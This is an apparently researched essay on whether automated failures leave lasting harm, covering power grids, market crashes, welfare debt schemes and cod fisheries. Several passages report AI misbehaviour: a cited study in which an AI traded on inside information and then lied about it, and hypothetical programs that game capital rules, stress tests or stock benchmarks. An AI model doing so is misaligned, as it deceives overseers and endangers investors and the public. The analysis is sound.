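Large transformers are the hardest parts to replace. Manufacturers build many of them to order, and a single transformer can weigh hundreds of tonnes. In 2024 the National Infrastructure Advisory Council, which advised the American president, reported waiting times of 80 to 210 weeks, or about one and a half to four years.

Power can be restored before a lost transformer is replaced. In 2013 gunmen damaged 17 transformers at the Metcalf substation in California. The utility avoided a major blackout by rerouting power, and it repaired the substation in 27 days. But rerouting and spares work only when the damage is local. Suppose a flaw destroys 100 large transformers in a country that has 20 usable spares and can obtain 40 new ones a year. The last replacement would arrive after two years. Operators would restore the most important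 areas first, so many people would have some power long before then, but for others the loss might be practically irreversible.

### What would make an outage permanent

A long outage becomes permanent only if it also destroys the means of repair. Repair crews need telephones, fuel and a way to pay contractors and suppliers, but mobile masts, filling stations and payment systems all need electricity. Engineers keep these services running with batteries, diesel generators and stored fuel, which gives them a limited time to restore the grid.

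Texas came close to losing control of such a loop in February 2021. Extreme cold reduced both gas production and electricity supply. Operators then cut power to some customers to protect the grid, including gas facilities that supplied power stations. This feedback made the shortage worse, although the cold itself did more damage. The grid operator later said the grid had been less than five minutes from complete collapse.

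A simple calculation shows what would be needed for decline to continue. Suppose a country can repair 50 substations a month with its whole grid running, and that its repair capacity falls in proportion to the share s of the grid that still works. Suppose also that ten substations a month fail through wear, theft or lack of parts. The grid recovers if

50s > 10

which means that more than 20% of it must still work. Below that tipping point, failures outpace repairs and the grid shrinks further. If neighbours can repair ten substations a month, however, the country recovers from any starting point. The numbers are invented, but they explain why outside help matters so much. A permanent loss would require extensive physical damage, a breakdown of local repair, and no outside region able and willing to help for as long as it took. Failed black starts alone would not be enough, since engineers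 could bring in generators.

There is strong evidence that modern grids can recover from the kinds of failure that have happened so far. Operators restored every grid in the cases above, and Ukraine has kept much of its grid working through years of deliberate attacks, with the help of equipment and electricity from other countries. The longest outages have followed social collapse as well as technical damage. Civil war in Liberia destroyed the country's main hydroelectric plant and most of the grid in Monrovia, the capital. The city had no public electricity for about 15 years, and the plant did not run again until 2016. The loss of electricity was reversible, but the harm to people who spent their whole childhood without power mostly was not.

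That record is a weaker guide to a flaw shared by many countries, because in nearly every case people outside the affected area still had power, parts and working communications. If many countries used the same controller, it could remove this advantage by causing outages in many places at once. The outages would last only if it also damaged equipment on a large scale, and no grid is known to have suffered such damage from its own automation. A permanent collapse remains possible, and engineers can describe the steps that would lead to it. There is good evidence for cascades and shared flaws, some evidence that software can physically damage equipment, and no evidence that recovery would fail everywhere.

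A temporary outage can cause permanent harm. The Texas health department attributed 246 deaths to the February 2021 storm and the power cuts that came with it, even though most customers had electricity again within days.

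## Whether economic shocks from automated decisions leave lasting losses

Markets should be among the easier systems to repair after an automated mistake, because a stock exchange can pause trading and even cancel completed trades. A grid operator has no equivalent way to undo a blackout. Two American market failures, in 2010 and 2012, tested the limits of these exchange powers.

### The Flash Crash of 2010

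On 6 May 2010 a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The sale began at 2:32 p.m., according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The company used a program that targeted 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

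That rule works badly in a panic. Suppose traders exchange 100,000 contracts in one minute. The program sells 9,000 in the next. If fast trading firms then pass the same contracts back and forth, volume may double and the program will sell 18,000, even though there are no new buyers. Staff of the market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, described such a loop in their joint report of September 2010. High-frequency traders, whose computers trade in fractions of a second, built up about 3,300 contracts and then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. Soon afterwards they traded 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds while adding only about 200 to their holdings.

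At 2:45 an automatic safeguard paused E-mini trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Schapiro (2010), then the SEC's chairman, said in her speech *Strengthening Our Equity Market Structure* that the main share indexes fell by more than 5% in five minutes and regained nearly all of that loss in the next 90 seconds.

Some individual shares did far worse. The prices of 324 securities moved by more than 60%, and many trades went through at a penny a share or less. Exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades that were at least 60% away from the earlier price, so an investor who had sold a $40 share for $15 got it back, but one who had sold it for $20 did not. Ordinary investors benefited, since their sell orders made up at least half of the cancelled share volume, according to the official findings quoted by the brokerage Themis Trading.

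Many other small investors had no such protection. They had placed stop-loss orders, which sell a share automatically once its price falls below a chosen level. Schapiro estimated that the crash triggered more than $2 billion of these orders in half an hour. If each sold at 10% below the day's closing price, the owners lost over $200 million. Most of that was a gain for the buyers, so the economy as a whole lost much less.

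The selling program is a fair example of misalignment. The fund wanted to protect itself against falling prices, but the only goal it gave the program was to match a set share of trading volume. How much of the crash the program caused is disputed. The futures exchange's owner objected that the sale was a small part of the day's trading, and American prosecutors later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large fake orders that afternoon. He pleaded guilty in 2016.

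### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of an error on one computer. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), Knight had written new code for its order router, a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. A technician copied the code to seven servers and missed the eighth, and nobody checked. The eighth server still held a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on.

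Power Peg originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step elsewhere and did not retest Power Peg. So when 212 small customer orders reached the eighth server, Power Peg kept sending orders to the market because it could no longer detect that the customer orders were complete. In about 45 minutes it made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. This left Knight with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and a short position of $3.15 billion.

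Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but the emails were not designed as alerts and staff did not act on them. Once trading began, engineers tried a rollback, which works only if the earlier version is sound. Knight's earlier version contained the fault, so when engineers removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, the old function ran on those servers too and the losses grew faster.

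Rules adopted after the Flash Crash contained part of the damage from Knight Capital's trading glitch. CMS's *SEC* (2012) summarises a statement by the regulator's chairman that new circuit breakers had paused trading in stocks whose prices swung sharply. Rexrode's *Cost of glitch for Knight Capital* (2012) reported that exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks. The other trades stood because prices had not moved far enough. For a share costing more than $50, for example, the rules allowed cancellation if the trade was at least 3% beyond the price that triggered the circuit breaker, according to Financial Planning's *Schapiro*.

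Knight's loss was permanent partly because regulators decided against having exchanges cancel more trades. Schapiro said there was no good reason to spread the cost of Knight's mistakes across the market. The decision was defensible, because cancelling more trades would have taken money from people who had traded in good faith and given other firms less reason to check their own software.

Knight Capital's shares fell by 75% in two days. Customers and lenders lost confidence, and Knight Capital Group (2012) announced that investors had paid $400 million for preferred stock convertible into about 73% of the company. Knight merged with another trading firm the following year. Most of the loss was permanent for its old shareholders, but other brokers took over its customers' orders within hours and the market kept operating. The cause was a malfunction, as it was with the faulty script at Kyoto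 University.

### How similar models can start a rush to sell

Knight was one firm, and everyone else could trade against it. It would be more serious if many firms' systems made the same decision at once.

In a simple example, ten funds own the same share. Each sells to limit its losses once the price has fallen by a set amount, and each sale lowers the price by another 1%. If the funds' thresholds are 2%, 4%, 6% and so on up to 20%, a 2% fall makes one fund sell. The total fall is then 3%, which is short of the next threshold, so the selling stops. If all ten funds use a model with a 2% threshold, the same shock makes them all sell and the price falls by 12% in total. The rule would be sensible if only one fund followed it. With a shared threshold of 5%, the 2% shock would have caused no sales, so a common model can make markets calmer on most days and more violent on a few.

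In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Jon Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, applies this argument to AI. He expects most banks and funds to rely on the same few leading models and data suppliers, because almost none of them can afford to build a frontier model. When their systems all sell at once, there are no buyers, and prices fall further than the news justifies. He cites August 2007, when funds that had independently chosen the same trading strategies all abandoned them together.

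The systems can act together without communicating. When one withdraws money, prices move, and the others respond to the price change by withdrawing too. Danielsson thinks banks aim for profit on perhaps 999 days in 1,000 and for survival on the remaining day, when each must choose whether to run or stay. If the shock is mild, staying is best, and AI that identifies it as mild will steady the market by holding its assets or buying more. If the shock threatens bankruptcy, the best choice is to sell before everyone else does. AI makes that decision faster, so a crisis that once took weeks might take hours. Its training data also contain few crises, so Danielsson expects it to be least reliable when the stakes are highest.

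Danielsson describes a slower danger that is closer to misalignment. Banks must satisfy published rules on capital and risk, which give an optimising system a fixed target. A program might find a way to borrow heavily that the rules don't count as borrowing, or arrange a portfolio to pass a stress test without reducing the underlying risk. The power controller that loaded every line just below its limit had the same flaw. If many banks use similar programs, they may all carry similar hidden risks, which regulators would discover only in a crisis. Danielsson also cites a controlled study by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn in which an AI told to make money and obey securities law traded on inside information, then lied about it.

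Regulators can halt trading, but Danielsson (2025) doubts that they could safely stop the AI. In his conference slides, *AI and financial stability*, he notes that a bank may be unable to function without its AI, so switching it off could cause more disruption than leaving it on. This mechanism is plausible, but he does not estimate how often it would operate.

### Experiments with artificial traders and depositors

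The evidence on whether language models copy one another is mixed. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes an experiment by Hansen and Lee (2025), who gave language models a task that financial professionals had done earlier. Each participant receives a private clue about an asset's value and sees what others have traded. The models followed their own clue 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. The models ignored their clue and copied the crowd, which is called a cascade, in at most 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for the professionals.

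This is reassuring only about herding that comes from copying others. Models can also act alike because they interpret the same news in the same way. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, cites work in which similar prompts led to correlated trades and other work in which models copied analysts' ratings in their instructions. The survey found no study that had applied standard measures of herding to live trading by agents. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* adds that no experiment has tested whether agents become more alike under stress, the condition that matters most for Danielsson's argument.

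More capable models may not reduce the risk of economic shocks. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that leading models tend to make the same mistakes, and more so as they become more capable. Shared mistakes do not cancel out in a large market as independent ones do. In the same study, however, prices moved closer to the true value as language models made up more of the traders. Both findings can hold if the models are usually right but make the same mistakes when they are wrong.

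Simulated markets also produce bubbles, but *Machine Spirits* (2026) concluded that it is hard to predict whether a market with language-model traders will have one. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found that AI traders have biases resembling people's, which together produce familiar market patterns. It also found that changing the traders' instructions could make the market more stable.

Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) provide the most direct test of a run, in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*. They put copies of a language model in three simulated settings and repeated each setting five times with each of seven models. Nobody told the agents to cause trouble, and each setting would have ended well if enough agents had cooperated.

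| Setting | What the agents decide | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Bank run | 15 depositors stay or withdraw over 12 rounds | 77% |
| Debt rollover | 8 lenders renew a loan or demand repayment | 83% |
| Crowdfunding | 15 backers pledge money or wait | 23% |

Withdrawals forced the bank to sell assets at a discount, which weakened it and gave the remaining depositors a reason to withdraw too. With four of the seven models, the bank failed every time. Crowdfunding was safer because hesitation did not destroy anything.

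Fu and colleagues then let depositors form a coalition whose members had to give notice before withdrawing. Bank failures fell to 26%. Having the bank pay depositors who promised to stay worked less well overall than unpaid commitments. The arrangements that worked best got many agents to commit early, before withdrawals began to trigger more withdrawals.

The 77% figure is not an estimate for real banks, because the researchers chose conditions in which failure was possible, every agent in a simulation used the same model, and there were no human depositors for comparison. Each agent also reported only a probability of withdrawing, and the simulation drew the action at random. A depositor who reported a 10% chance in each of the 12 rounds would have a 72% chance of withdrawing at some point. Some of the runs may therefore reflect mild, repeated doubt that a person would probably not have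 acted on.

Deposit insurance, which repays savers if a bank fails, reduces bank runs in simulations as it does in practice. In *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026), a simulation based on the American bank failures of 2023, 81.3% of uninsured depositors withdrew, compared with 34.5% of insured ones. The insured figure is still striking because those depositors had little to gain by withdrawing.

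### What financial authorities have concluded

Official bodies take correlated behaviour seriously but have not found that AI has caused a crisis. In November 2024 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from major economies, listed correlated behaviour among the main vulnerabilities that AI could worsen, along with reliance on a few suppliers, cyberattacks and poorly understood models. In an October 2025 follow-up, the Board found that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring how firms use AI and lacked comparable data.

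In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee raised the possibility that a trading model might learn that it makes more money when markets are under stress, and then act to make stress more likely, although nobody intended that. This would be misalignment in the strict sense, but the committee did not report any such case. A 2024 survey by the Bank and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority found that only 2% of firms' uses of AI involved fully autonomous decisions, which limited how much harm of this kind was possible then. That share has probably grown since, as agents have become much more capable.

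The International Monetary Fund's *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2024 found that AI-managed exchange-traded funds replaced their holdings about once a month, while most other actively managed share funds took more than a year. Some of the AI funds also traded more during the market turmoil of March 2020, which could be a sign of herding. These funds were a tiny part of the market, so the finding is suggestive at best.

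### Whether output returns after a crisis

Share prices can fall without a loss of output. Computerised selling meant to limit investors' losses contributed to the crash of 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones index fell by almost 23% in a day. The Federal Reserve promised to lend freely, the banks survived, and the next American recession did not begin until 1990.

Lasting economic damage is a form of hysteresis, in which production stays lower after the shock that reduced it has ended. Economists have several explanations for it: workers lose skills while unemployed, firms cancel research and investment, and when banks fail, their knowledge of which borrowers are reliable is lost.

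The difference in cost is large. Suppose that a crisis cuts output by 5% for ever, and that society discounts the future at a rate three percentage points higher than the economy's growth rate. The loss, measured in years of current output, is

0.05 / 0.03 ≈ 1.67

If the gap instead closes evenly over three years, the loss is the area of a triangle:

½ × 3 × 0.05 = 0.075

Discounting barely changes the cost of the temporary loss because it ends so soon. The permanent gap costs about 22 times as much, although the two crises look identical on the first day. Once the chance of a permanent gap exceeds about 4%, the permanent case therefore accounts for most of the expected loss. However, the cost of a permanent gap depends heavily on the discount rate. It is five years of output if the rate is one percentage point above growth, and one year if the rate is five points above.

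The best-known evidence for permanent losses is *Growth Dynamics: The Myth of Economic Recovery* (2008), in which Valerie Cerra and Sweta Saxena studied up to 190 countries. They estimated that output was about 7.5% lower after a banking crisis than it would otherwise have been, and that countries had regained very little of this ten years later. The loss was about 4% after a currency crisis and about 10% after both together. Growth usually resumed, but most countries did not have a period of unusually fast growth to make up the lost output.

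Estimates of permanent losses from crises may be too high, because many countries have an unsustainable boom beforehand. If researchers project the boom forward, ordinary growth afterwards looks like a permanent loss. Cerra and Saxena found that forecasters had been too optimistic before crises. Causation can also run the other way, since a lasting slowdown in productivity can bankrupt borrowers and so bring down banks. Cerra and Saxena tested for this and still found persistent losses, but such tests cannot completely rule out reverse causation.

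In *Is Economic Recovery a Myth?* (2014), Coen Teulings and Nick Zubanov criticised Cerra and Saxena for working out the long-run path of output from estimates of year-to-year growth, because small errors in the model could build up. Teulings and Zubanov estimated output at each later date directly. They found a loss of around 10% with little sign of recovery, which supported Cerra and Saxena's conclusion.

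In 2017, Christina and David Romer found a more moderate average loss in 24 advanced economies. They rated financial distress from reports written at the time, to avoid labelling an episode a crisis only because output later fell. The loss was persistent and varied greatly between countries, partly because the distress differed in severity and duration. Michael Bordo and Joseph Haubrich had also found that fast recoveries usually followed deep American recessions since the 1880s, even after financial crises. Exceptions included the slump of the 1930s and the years after 2008.

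Those exceptions can be enormously costly. In 2018 Regis Barnichon, Christian Matthes and Alexander Ziegenbein estimated the lifetime cost of the 2007–08 financial crisis at about $70,000 per American. In the pandemic recession of 2020, by contrast, American output fell much faster than in 2008 but passed its earlier level within about a year, helped by very large public spending and by banks that stayed sound.

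The studies give good reason to expect lasting losses from a severe banking crisis, though the size of those losses is uncertain. They do not suggest that a trading failure alone would cause such losses. Anyone who predicts permanent economic harm from automated trading has to explain how the failure would reach the banks and why central banks could not contain it. Danielsson answers that the timing of a shock matters more than its size. The Chase outage of November 2026 happened on an ordinary Monday and was a nuisance. Had it happened during a banking panic, customers might have taken a missing payment as a sign that the bank was insolvent, and the officials who could reassure them would already have been busy.

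### Households that cannot wait

National output can recover from a shock even when some people never do. Steven Davis and Till von Wachter found in 2011 that American men who lost long-held jobs in mass layoffs when national unemployment was below 6% lost, on average, 1.4 years' worth of their earlier earnings over the rest of their working lives. The loss was 2.8 years' worth for men laid off when unemployment was above 8%. These layoffs were sudden, unlike the gradual displacement of human labour. A decision that costs the state almost nothing to reverse can also permanently harm a household with no savings, and two governments have provided detailed evidence of this.

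#### Robodebt in Australia

Australia pays some benefits every fortnight, based on what a person earned in that fortnight. From 2015, the government looked for overpayments by dividing each person's yearly income from tax records evenly across the year. If the average was higher than the income the person had reported, a computer system sent them a request to explain the difference. People who could not explain it, often because they needed payslips from several years earlier, received a bill.

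The method fails for anyone with irregular work. Suppose somebody earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and receives a benefit of $500 a fortnight for the other half. The benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100 a fortnight. The person earned nothing while on the benefit, so they owe nothing. Averaging spreads the earnings over the whole year, at $500 a fortnight, so it reduces the benefit by $200 in each of 13 fortnights and produces a false debt of $2,600.

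Staff had previously treated such discrepancies as a reason to investigate, and often checked with employers. Automation removed most of this work and raised the number of reviews from around 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. When approving a settlement in 2021, Federal Court judge Bernard Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

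The government refunded the money, cancelled the remaining debts and paid A$112 million under the settlement. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation. But the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, had heard from the mothers of two young men who killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, was confident that there had been other such deaths. She also recorded years of fear and shame among people who had done nothing wrong, and a loss of trust in government that refunds did not repair.

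Holmes called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". The software applied the rule officials had given it, so neither a malfunction nor a misaligned objective caused the failure. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging in this way did not comply with the law, but officials went ahead without making this clear to the cabinet. By the Commission's figures, the scheme cost about A$971 million and saved about A$406 million.

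Robodebt is also some evidence against the view that institutions learn from using automated systems. Complaints were widespread by the start of 2017, and that March a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, so no higher body considered the question and the ruling was not published. Averaging continued until November 2019, although nothing technical prevented officials from stopping it sooner. They stopped it within two months of receiving firm advice from the government's senior legal adviser.

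#### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, parents received an allowance in advance for most of their childcare costs and later had to prove what they had spent. From 2013 the tax authority used a self-learning model to score how likely applications were to contain errors. Officials then examined those with the highest scores. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and the Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that using it was unlawful and discriminatory.

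The model affected who came under suspicion, but a separate rule determined how much they lost. If parents could not prove that they had paid their full share of the costs, the tax authority reclaimed the whole year's allowance. For example, a family with costs of €20,000 and an allowance of €18,000 had to pay the remaining €2,000 itself. If it had paid only €1,500, a proportionate rule might have reclaimed €450, but the tax authority demanded the full €18,000. It also refused payment plans to many parents whom it accused, often on little evidence, of intent or gross negligence.

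*Ongekend onrecht* (Unprecedented Injustice), a parliamentary committee's report published in December 2020, found that ministers, officials, parliament and the administrative courts had all failed to uphold basic principles of the rule of law. The government resigned the next month. Parents who appealed had usually lost because the highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing rule for years before abandoning it in October 2019.

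The committee began with about 300 families caught up in an investigation of one childminding agency. A team of officials had started that investigation without relying on the model. By 2025 the government had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. Each was entitled to at least €30,000, and the state also cancelled or paid many of their debts. The payments could not restore the homes, jobs and marriages that some had lost, or the years their children had spent in poverty.

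One of the most serious claims is that the scandal caused parents to lose custody of their children. Statistics Netherlands counted more than 1,600 children of affected parents whom the authorities had placed outside the home, but this count alone does not show how many placements the scandal caused. When it compared these families with similar ones, it found no evidence that the scandal had made such placements more common. The comparison concerns averages, so it does not rule out harm in particular families.

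The Dutch case involved some misalignment. The model was built to find applications that resembled past errors, but officials treated a high score as a reason to suspect fraud. Even a perfectly accurate model, though, would have sent honest parents with incomplete paperwork to officials who then demanded full repayment. Most of the harm came from the repayment rule and the institutions that defended it.

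A misaligned system could do the same kind of damage without an unlawful policy. If a benefits agency rewarded a program for the amount of debt it recovered, the program might learn that people with irregular incomes and few records seldom contest a bill. Its reports would show rising recoveries, just as the fishery program's reports showed that it had met its target. The agency would then depend on complaints, appeals and legal review to find the fault, and these took years to work in both countries. A rule suspending collection during appeals would have prevented many of the losses that later refunds could not repair.

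## Whether automated resource management could cause ecological collapse

A benefits agency can at least return money it should not have collected, but a ministry that has allowed overfishing can only stop the fishing and wait for the stock to recover, which depends on how many fish are left to breed.

### A small error in the growth rate

Fisheries scientists often describe the growth of a stock with the logistic equation. A stock of size N grows each year by

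rN(1 − N/K)

where K is the largest stock the water can support and r is the growth rate when fish are scarce. Growth is fastest when the stock is at half of K, and it then equals rK/4. That is the largest catch the stock can sustain.

Suppose the carrying capacity K is 1,000 and a program estimates the growth rate r at 0.4. By that estimate, the largest sustainable catch is 100, so a fixed quota of 90 looks safe, and the program predicts that the stock will settle at about 658. If r is actually 0.34, the largest sustainable catch is 85, so the quota exceeds growth at every stock size and the stock declines however large it was at the start.

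The decline is hard to notice because it is slow and the boats still land their full quota every year. The stock takes about 41 years to fall from 658 to 379, and when it is around 500 it loses only about 1% a year. Surveys are much less precise than that. For example, Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026) estimates a spawning stock of 542,000 tonnes, with a 95% range from 423,000 to 696,000.

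Suppose the ministry eventually learns the true growth rate and cuts the quota to 80, which is below the real limit. The cut works only if enough fish remain. Growth equals a quota Q at two stock sizes:

N = (K/2) × (1 ± √(1 − 4Q/(rK)))

With a quota of 80, the stock's annual growth equals the catch at two stock sizes, about 379 and 621. Between these sizes, the stock grows by more than the boats take, so it rises to 621. Below 379, it cannot replace 80 a year and shrinks to nothing. If the stock is already down to 350, cutting the quota from 90 to 80 only delays its collapse from about 11 years away to about 21.

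This tipping point exists only because of the fishing, so the ministry can remove it by closing the fishery. With no catch, even a stock of 100 would grow back to 500 in about six and a half years.

### When closure comes too late

The logistic equation can overestimate how well very small stocks recover, because it assumes that any number of fish above zero can grow back. A real stock may have a minimum viable population, below which deaths outnumber births, for instance because predators take a larger share of the few fish left. Suppose this minimum is 100 and the equation holds above it.

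| Stock | Natural growth per year | Quota of 90 | Quota of 80 | Fishery closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 85 | Declines | Recovers | Recovers |
| 350 | 77 | Declines | Declines | Recovers |
| 150 | 43 | Declines | Declines | Recovers |
| 90 | Negative | Declines | Declines | Declines |

With the quota still at 90, the stock falls from 379 to 100 in about 12 years. The decline is fastest at the end, when the stock drops from 200 to 100 in only about two years. A ministry that needs three years to survey the stock, analyse the results and change the quota could act too late.

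Setting the catch as a share of the stock is safer than setting a fixed quota. If boats take 18% a year and r is 0.34, the stock settles near 470 and the catch near 85, so the error in r does little harm. But the ministry has to know how many fish there are. If its surveys overestimate the stock by a factor of two, the boats take 36% a year, which is more than the stock can replace at any size, and the stock dies out. Canada used this kind of rule for its northern cod, and it failed in much the same way.

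### The collapse of the northern cod

Human institutions, not AI, made the decisions that led to the northern cod's collapse. Scientists estimated the stock, and ministers set the quotas.

Emery (1992), in *The Northern Cod Crisis*, a research paper for the Canadian parliament, reports that boats caught about 250,000 tonnes of northern cod a year off Newfoundland and Labrador in the century before 1950. Large trawlers raised the catch to about 800,000 tonnes in 1968, but ten years later it was below 140,000. Canada took control of fishing within 200 nautical miles of its coast in 1977 and later adopted a target of catching about 16% of the fishable stock each year. The stock seemed to be recovering, and the quota rose from 135,000 tonnes in 1978 to 266,000 in 1984.

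In early 1989 new calculations showed that scientists had overestimated the cod stock and underestimated how many fish the boats were killing. Keeping to the 16% rule would have meant a quota of 125,000 tonnes, but the fisheries minister set it at 235,000 to limit job losses. The next year a review panel led by Leslie Harris called for an urgent cut in fishing, but the minister refused to reduce the 1990 quota further because of the hardship it would cause.

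| Year | Quota (thousand tonnes) | Catch (thousand tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 266 | 269 |
| 1989 | 235 | 253 |
| 1990 | 199 | 219 |
| 1991 | 190 | 150 |

By 1991 boats were landing far less than the quota, so the quota no longer limited the catch. In June 1992 an international group of scientists advised that the 16% rule now implied a catch of about 50,000 tonnes. By then the spawning stock was between 72,000 and 110,000 tonnes, down from 1.6 million tonnes thirty years earlier and about 400,000 tonnes four years earlier. On 2 July the government closed the fishery for two years and offered emergency payments to about 19,000 fishermen and plant workers.

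Researchers still disagree about what caused the northern cod collapse. Emery lists excessive quotas and foreign fishing alongside unusually cold water, seals and a shortage of capelin, the small fish that cod eat. Walters and Maguire (1996), in *Lessons for Stock Assessment from the Northern Cod Collapse*, blame optimistic assessments and warn against judging a stock by how much commercial boats catch for a given effort. Cod gather in dense groups and better equipment makes them easier to find, so a boat's catches can stay high while the stock shrinks. Shelton (2005), in *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse*, objects that researchers had not checked all the supposed lessons against the data.

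A quota program that simply applied the 16% rule would probably have done better in 1989, because it would have cut the quota to 125,000 tonnes regardless of the effect on jobs. In earlier years, though, it would have used the same mistaken estimates as the scientists and set much the same quotas. Fishermen in small boats had seen their catches fall in the mid-1980s and questioned the official view of the stock. A minister could have listened to them, but a program could have used their evidence only if its designers had thought to include it.

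### How far the cod have recovered

The closure was meant to last two years but lasted 32, although some small inshore fisheries continued. If the cod had followed the logistic equation with the growth rate used above, a stock at a tenth of its capacity would have grown to half its capacity before the end of the 1990s.

One reason for the delay is that more cod were dying of natural causes. *Increased natural mortality at low abundance can generate an Allee effect* models a stock in which the natural death rate rises as numbers fall. An Allee effect means that a population grows more slowly per head when it is small. In the model, the stock can recover very slowly even if nobody fishes. The paper reports that northern cod declined by an estimated 99% between 1962 and 1992, and that their natural death rate doubled in the 1990s and stayed high for over a decade. Cod also had less food, because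 capelin collapsed in 1991 and, according to the 2026 assessment, have still not returned to their earlier numbers. This is a case of hysteresis, since catches fell to a small fraction of their old level but the stock did not return to its old size.

The northern cod stock has grown since. The 2026 assessment gives a 70% probability that it is in the "healthy zone", and in June the fisheries minister raised the quota from 38,000 to 59,000 tonnes. According to the Government of Canada's *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent* (2026), the stock is healthy for the first time since 1992. Conservation groups are less sure, and Oceans North (2026) wanted more precaution, although the projections gave the stock at least a 60% chance of staying in the healthy zone under the new quota.

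Oceana Canada's *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn’t Mean Recovery* attributes the new status largely to changed benchmarks, and the official assessments partly support this. In Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2024*, the stock left the critical zone because scientists had lowered the limit, while their estimates of the stock barely changed. The 2026 assessment warns that revised benchmarks have made the stock's status improve faster than its biomass. But it also estimates that the spawning stock grew from 338,000 tonnes in 2024 to 542,000 in 2026, so the benchmarks can't explain all of the improvement.

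A program rewarded for keeping a stock in the healthy zone could exploit this weakness without anyone intending it. The benchmark depends partly on how much cod weigh at each age, so if poor conditions produced smaller fish, the benchmark could fall and the program's score could improve.

Neighbouring stocks have done much worse. Fisheries and Oceans Canada (2026) reports that cod in the northern Gulf of St Lawrence have been in the critical zone since 1990 and were at 30% of the limit in 2025. Fisheries and Oceans Canada also reports that the stock south of Newfoundland has been in the critical zone since 2000. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *4X5Y Atlantic Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment in 2024* (2026) found that the stock off south-west Nova Scotia was at 24% of its limit in 2025. These stocks are not extinct, and Atlantic cod remain plentiful in some other waters. After a quarter of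 a century or more, it is still unknown whether these stocks can recover.

Some losses were permanent even where the stock recovered. Hakai Magazine's *Want to Save a Failing Fishery?* describes modelling by Rebecca Schijns and colleagues, which suggests that careful management after 1977 could have sustained a catch of around 200,000 tonnes a year. If so, Canada lost roughly six million tonnes of catch during the closure. The commercial fishery stayed closed for 32 years, long enough for a 35-year-old fisherman to reach 67 before it reopened.

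### Programs that learn to set quotas

Since the cod collapse, researchers have begun to test whether machine learning could manage fisheries better than the usual rules. Carl Boettiger, Marcus Lapeyrolerie and colleagues train reinforcement learning agents to set catch quotas in simulated fisheries. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions* (2022), their agent learned near-optimal quotas for a simple simulated stock without being given the equation that governed the stock.

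*Pretty darn good control* (2023) uses a harder simulation with three interacting species. The agent did better than both standard rules, which are to leave a fixed number of fish in the water or to catch a fixed share. Its policy resembled the first rule, except that the number it left depended on how plentiful the other species were. This is an advantage because a cod quota that ignores capelin, for example, will be too high when capelin are scarce.

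*Using machine learning to inform harvest control rule design* (2024) examines Alberta walleye, a freshwater fish whose breeding success varies greatly from year to year. Managers cannot observe the whole stock, so the researchers asked whether knowing the average weight of the fish as well as the stock size would lead to better decisions.

These results come from simulations, and none of these agents set the quota for a real fishery. An agent can learn without being given the equation, but somebody has to write the simulation it learns in. If the simulated fish have a growth rate of 0.4 and the real ones 0.34, more training only makes the agent better at managing the simulated fish. Designers can reduce this risk by training the agent on many possible growth rates, but it will then catch less in years when the stock is doing well.

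A perfect simulation would not fix a badly written objective. Suppose an agent maximises the total catch over 20 years, and fish left in the water at the end count for nothing. In the fishery described earlier, its best plan is to reduce the stock to 500, take 85 a year and catch the remaining 500 at the end. The plan is the same over 5 years or 50. An agent with the correct growth rate would carry it out more precisely than one without. The remedy is to give the remaining fish a value, which means deciding what a living stock is worth to people who will fish it later.

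### Language models sharing a fishery

Several countries or companies often fish the same stock, and each may soon have an AI agent make its decisions. GovSim, introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), tests whether groups of language models can share a resource without destroying it. In its fishery, five agents each choose how many tonnes to catch every month and then talk to one another. The lake holds up to 100 tonnes, and the fish left after each month's catch double, up to that limit. The agents can therefore take 10 tonnes each per month indefinitely. If they take 12 each, they empty the lake in the third month.

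Most models failed to sustain the resource, and even the best did so in fewer than 54% of runs. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most of these failures to poor reasoning about the long-term effects of a catch. Groups did better when the prompt described what would happen if everyone took the same amount. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) found that large models could cooperate without this hint, but smaller ones needed it.

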